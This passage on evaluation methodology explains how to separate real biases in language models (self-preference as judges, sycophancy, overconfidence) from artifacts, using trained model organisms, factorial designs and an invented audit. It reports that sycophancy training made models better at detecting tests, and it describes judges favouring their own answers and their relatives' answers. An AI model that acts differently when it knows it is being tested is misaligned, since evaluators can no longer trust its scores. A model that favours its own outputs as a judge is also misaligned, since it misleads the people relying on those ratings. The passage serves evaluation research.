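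Training can also damage a model in ways that make it easier to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation quality but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. In another set, two models showed their trained behaviour equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A test might pick out such a model because of the damage rather than the bias. A useful comparison is a model given the same amount of training on neutral material.

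Wang and colleagues also measured the trained behaviour on pairs of questions that differed only in whether the trigger was present. For self-preference, the trigger would be authorship. A model trained to favour its own answers should overrate them when they are labelled as its own but not when they are labelled as another model's. If it overrates them under both labels, the training has raised its ratings generally and the positive control has failed.

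To limit the damage from training, they blended each trained model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

Researchers could use the same formula to make a series of models with increasing bias, for example at *q* = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A good test should give higher scores as the bias grows, though the behaviour may not increase in equal steps.

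*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports another side effect. Training on sycophantic examples made three of four models significantly better at noticing that they were being tested, while measures of misalignment rose by less than 5 points. A model that notices a test may behave differently in it, so its score might not reflect how biased it is elsewhere.

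If a test relies on a grader, researchers can check the grader separately with prepared texts. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used replies written at five levels of sycophancy, and the ratings from four model graders rose with the level. The prepared texts should also include warm replies that disagree with the user and cold replies that agree, to catch a scale that measures only warmth.

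### Separating the suspected feature from everything else

Suppose researchers ask a model "How sure are you?" about its own answer and "What is the chance that it is right?" about another model's answer, and it gives 80% for its own and 66% for the other. The 14-point gap could come from who wrote the answer or from how the question was worded. Researchers can separate the two effects by asking both questions about both answers.

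| | "How sure are you?" | "What is the chance that it is right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 80% | 74% |
| Another model's answer | 72% | 66% |

Authorship accounts for 8 points and wording for 6. If the first figure were 80% and the other three 66%, the gap would appear only when authorship and the first wording occurred together. An average authorship effect of 7 points would then be misleading, because the effect would be 14 points with the first wording and zero with the other.

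Gupta and colleagues used the same approach in their audit of SycEval, adding the combination that the original test had left out. To check whether extra text alone affected the answers, they also tried a sentence that was as long as the formatting instruction but contained no instruction. They sampled 20 replies per question instead of taking only the most probable one, because a model that gives in to a user 20% of the time would seem never to give in if researchers recorded only its most probable reply.

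The matched control then repeats each run without the feature under study, as Huang and Zhang did when they replayed conversations without the user's objection. For a model judge, the equivalent is to see how other judges score the same work. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, uses this difference of differences:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for others).

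Suppose a judge gives itself 7 and the other models 5, while the other judges give that model 8 and the others 7. Its self-preference is (7 − 5) − (8 − 7) = +1. Strictness cancels because a strict judge lowers both of the scores it gives, and subtracting the other judges' gap removes the real difference in quality as those judges see it. GPT-5.6-sol was the strictest judge on the panel, but its self-preference was +0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5's was +0.11. The figure could also be higher because a model writes in the style it prefers as a judge.

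Known outcomes are a better standard than other judges' opinions. Michael and colleagues used life tables as the equivalent of known outcomes. Coding tasks also have outcomes, if the tests that grade the solutions are reliable.

### Agreement between different instruments

Two tests can agree because they measure the same bias or because they share the same artifact. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these cases apart. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the results. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

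The table gives two invented sets of correlations across a group of models. The traits are overconfidence and sycophancy, and the methods are questionnaires and behaviour.

| Pair of measures | Good tests | Tests dominated by method |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15 | 0.10 |

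In the last column, a model's score depends mostly on the format of the test. Yes-bias could cause this, because a model that agrees with most statements would score high on both questionnaires.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria for a study of ergonomics, and *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three of them to language models playing characters. The second study ran 360 comparisons of methods for measuring personality traits:

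- In 99%, two measures of the same trait correlated significantly.
- In 79%, that correlation was higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- In 71%, it was higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.

Only 68% of the measures met all three criteria, even though measures of the same trait correlated fairly well, at 0.73 on average. A researcher who checked only whether two methods agreed would have accepted nearly all of them. The results were weakest for creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, while measures of respectfulness and emotional volatility always met all three criteria.

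Most researchers check only for agreement. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models as measuring tools. For 38 of them, the researchers had compared the results with another measure of the same thing, and for eight they reported no validation. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of validation. Andric measured altruism in three ways, which is more than most, but didn't measure a second trait, so we can't tell whether the measures were specific to altruism.

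The methods should also have different weaknesses. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar grid for language models, with paraphrasing, translation and assigned personas as the methods. These are useful checks on wording, but yes-bias could affect every version of a questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) instead compares models' self-reports with ratings of their behaviour. It uses human raters because model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

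A correlation of 0.40 across 25 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69, so 25 models are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.20. Studies of simulated characters or individual questions can have much larger samples, but they measure differences within a model, not between models.

Different ways of measuring bias can also produce opposite results for the same model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured self-preference among judges of medical answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, which made it the most self-critical judge by that measure. Yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing ones, partly because its answers were among the best. But when the study compared how different judges ranked the same answer, the two GPT judges, including Terra, still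 showed the strongest self-preference. A strict judge can give its own answers low marks and still rank them too high, so raw scores alone would have hidden Terra's self-preference.

### An invented audit

In an invented example, a coding agent predicts that it will succeed on 85% of a set of tasks but succeeds on 60%, a gap of 25 points. Researchers want to know whether the agent overrates itself in particular.

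Some automated tests had rejected correct solutions, and correcting the grading raises the agent's success rate to 66%. The tasks also came from a collection that favoured problems earlier models had failed. On a random sample of tasks not selected this way, with correct grading, the agent predicts an 86% success rate and achieves 74%.

Next, the researchers ask for the chance of failure in a separate conversation. The agent answers 20%, so its two answers add up to 106%. If yes-bias raises both answers equally, it adds 3 points to each, and the corrected prediction is 83%. Finally, they ask the agent about another model that also succeeds on 74% of the tasks. It gives that model an 83% chance of success and a 23% chance of failure, so the corrected prediction is 80%.

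| Stage | Prediction | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Correct grading | 85% | 66% | 19 points |
| Unselected tasks | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| Yes-bias removed | 83% | 74% | 9 points |
| Same questions about the other model | 80% | 74% | 6 points |

Of the original 25 points, 6 come from grading, 7 from task selection and 3 from yes-bias. The other 9 are a real error in the agent's forecasts. Of those, 6 are general overestimation, because the agent also makes that error about the other model, and 3 are specific to its forecasts about itself. Training the agent to be more modest about itself would therefore remove at most 3 of the 25 points.

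A simulated respondent can check this result. Suppose it correctly predicts 74% success on the unselected tasks and predicts 73% on the original ones, because the agent's own prediction was also one point lower there. The original test recorded 60% success, so this respondent would appear overconfident by 13 points, or by 16 if it had the agent's yes-bias. The agent appeared overconfident by 25 points, which is 9 more than the respondent with yes-bias and matches the gap left by the step-by-step corrections.

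With 500 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 2 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce the 9-point gap. The 3-point difference between the two models is much less certain. If the models' successes are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, and the researchers would need about 1,700 tasks to reduce it to 1.5. They would need fewer if the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

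Even a reliable 3-point difference might come from differential regression, so the researchers should also compare the two models on hard tasks and have the other model make the same forecasts.

### Corrections that hide or create bias

The order of the corrections can change how much of the gap each artifact seems to explain. Suppose the process that selected difficult tasks also collected most of the faulty tests, so that the agent achieves 72% on the random sample even with the original grading. If researchers correct for task selection first, the gap falls by 11 points, from 25 to 14, and correcting the grading removes only 2 more. If they correct the grading first, that removes 6 points and correcting for selection removes 7. The remaining gap is 12 points either way, so researchers can report it along with each artifact's average contribution over both orders, 9 points for selection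 and 4 for grading.

The correction for yes-bias can change the final result. The agent's two answers added up to 106%, and the audit assumed that each was 3 points too high, which gives a gap of 9 points. If the whole excess was in the answer about success, the corrected prediction is 80% and the gap is 6 points. If it was all in the answer about failure, the prediction stays at 86% and the gap is 12 points.

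A correction can also remove real bias. If optimism raised the agent's forecast of success by 6 points without affecting its forecast of failure, the yes-bias correction would subtract 3 points of that optimism. Similarly, in research on people, Harris and colleagues controlled for how common events were and removed any effect of egocentrism along with the statistical artifact.

In a test of whether a model favours itself, a model from another developer is a better comparison than a relative. If the model also favours its relatives, comparing it with one of them hides part of its bias toward itself. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol ranked its relative GPT-5.6-luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked GPT-5.6-luna fourth.

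Researchers can use a deliberately biased model to estimate how much real bias their corrections remove. In the invented audit, they could train a copy of the agent to raise forecasts of its own success by 10 points, confirm that it does so, and run it through every step. If the self-specific part of the gap rises from 3 points to 13, the corrections have left the added bias intact. If it rises only to 9, they have removed 4 of the 10 added points. The agent's original 3 points may then reflect a bias of about 5, assuming the corrections remove the same share of natural bias as of trained bias. The researchers could check that assumption by adding the bias in more than one way.
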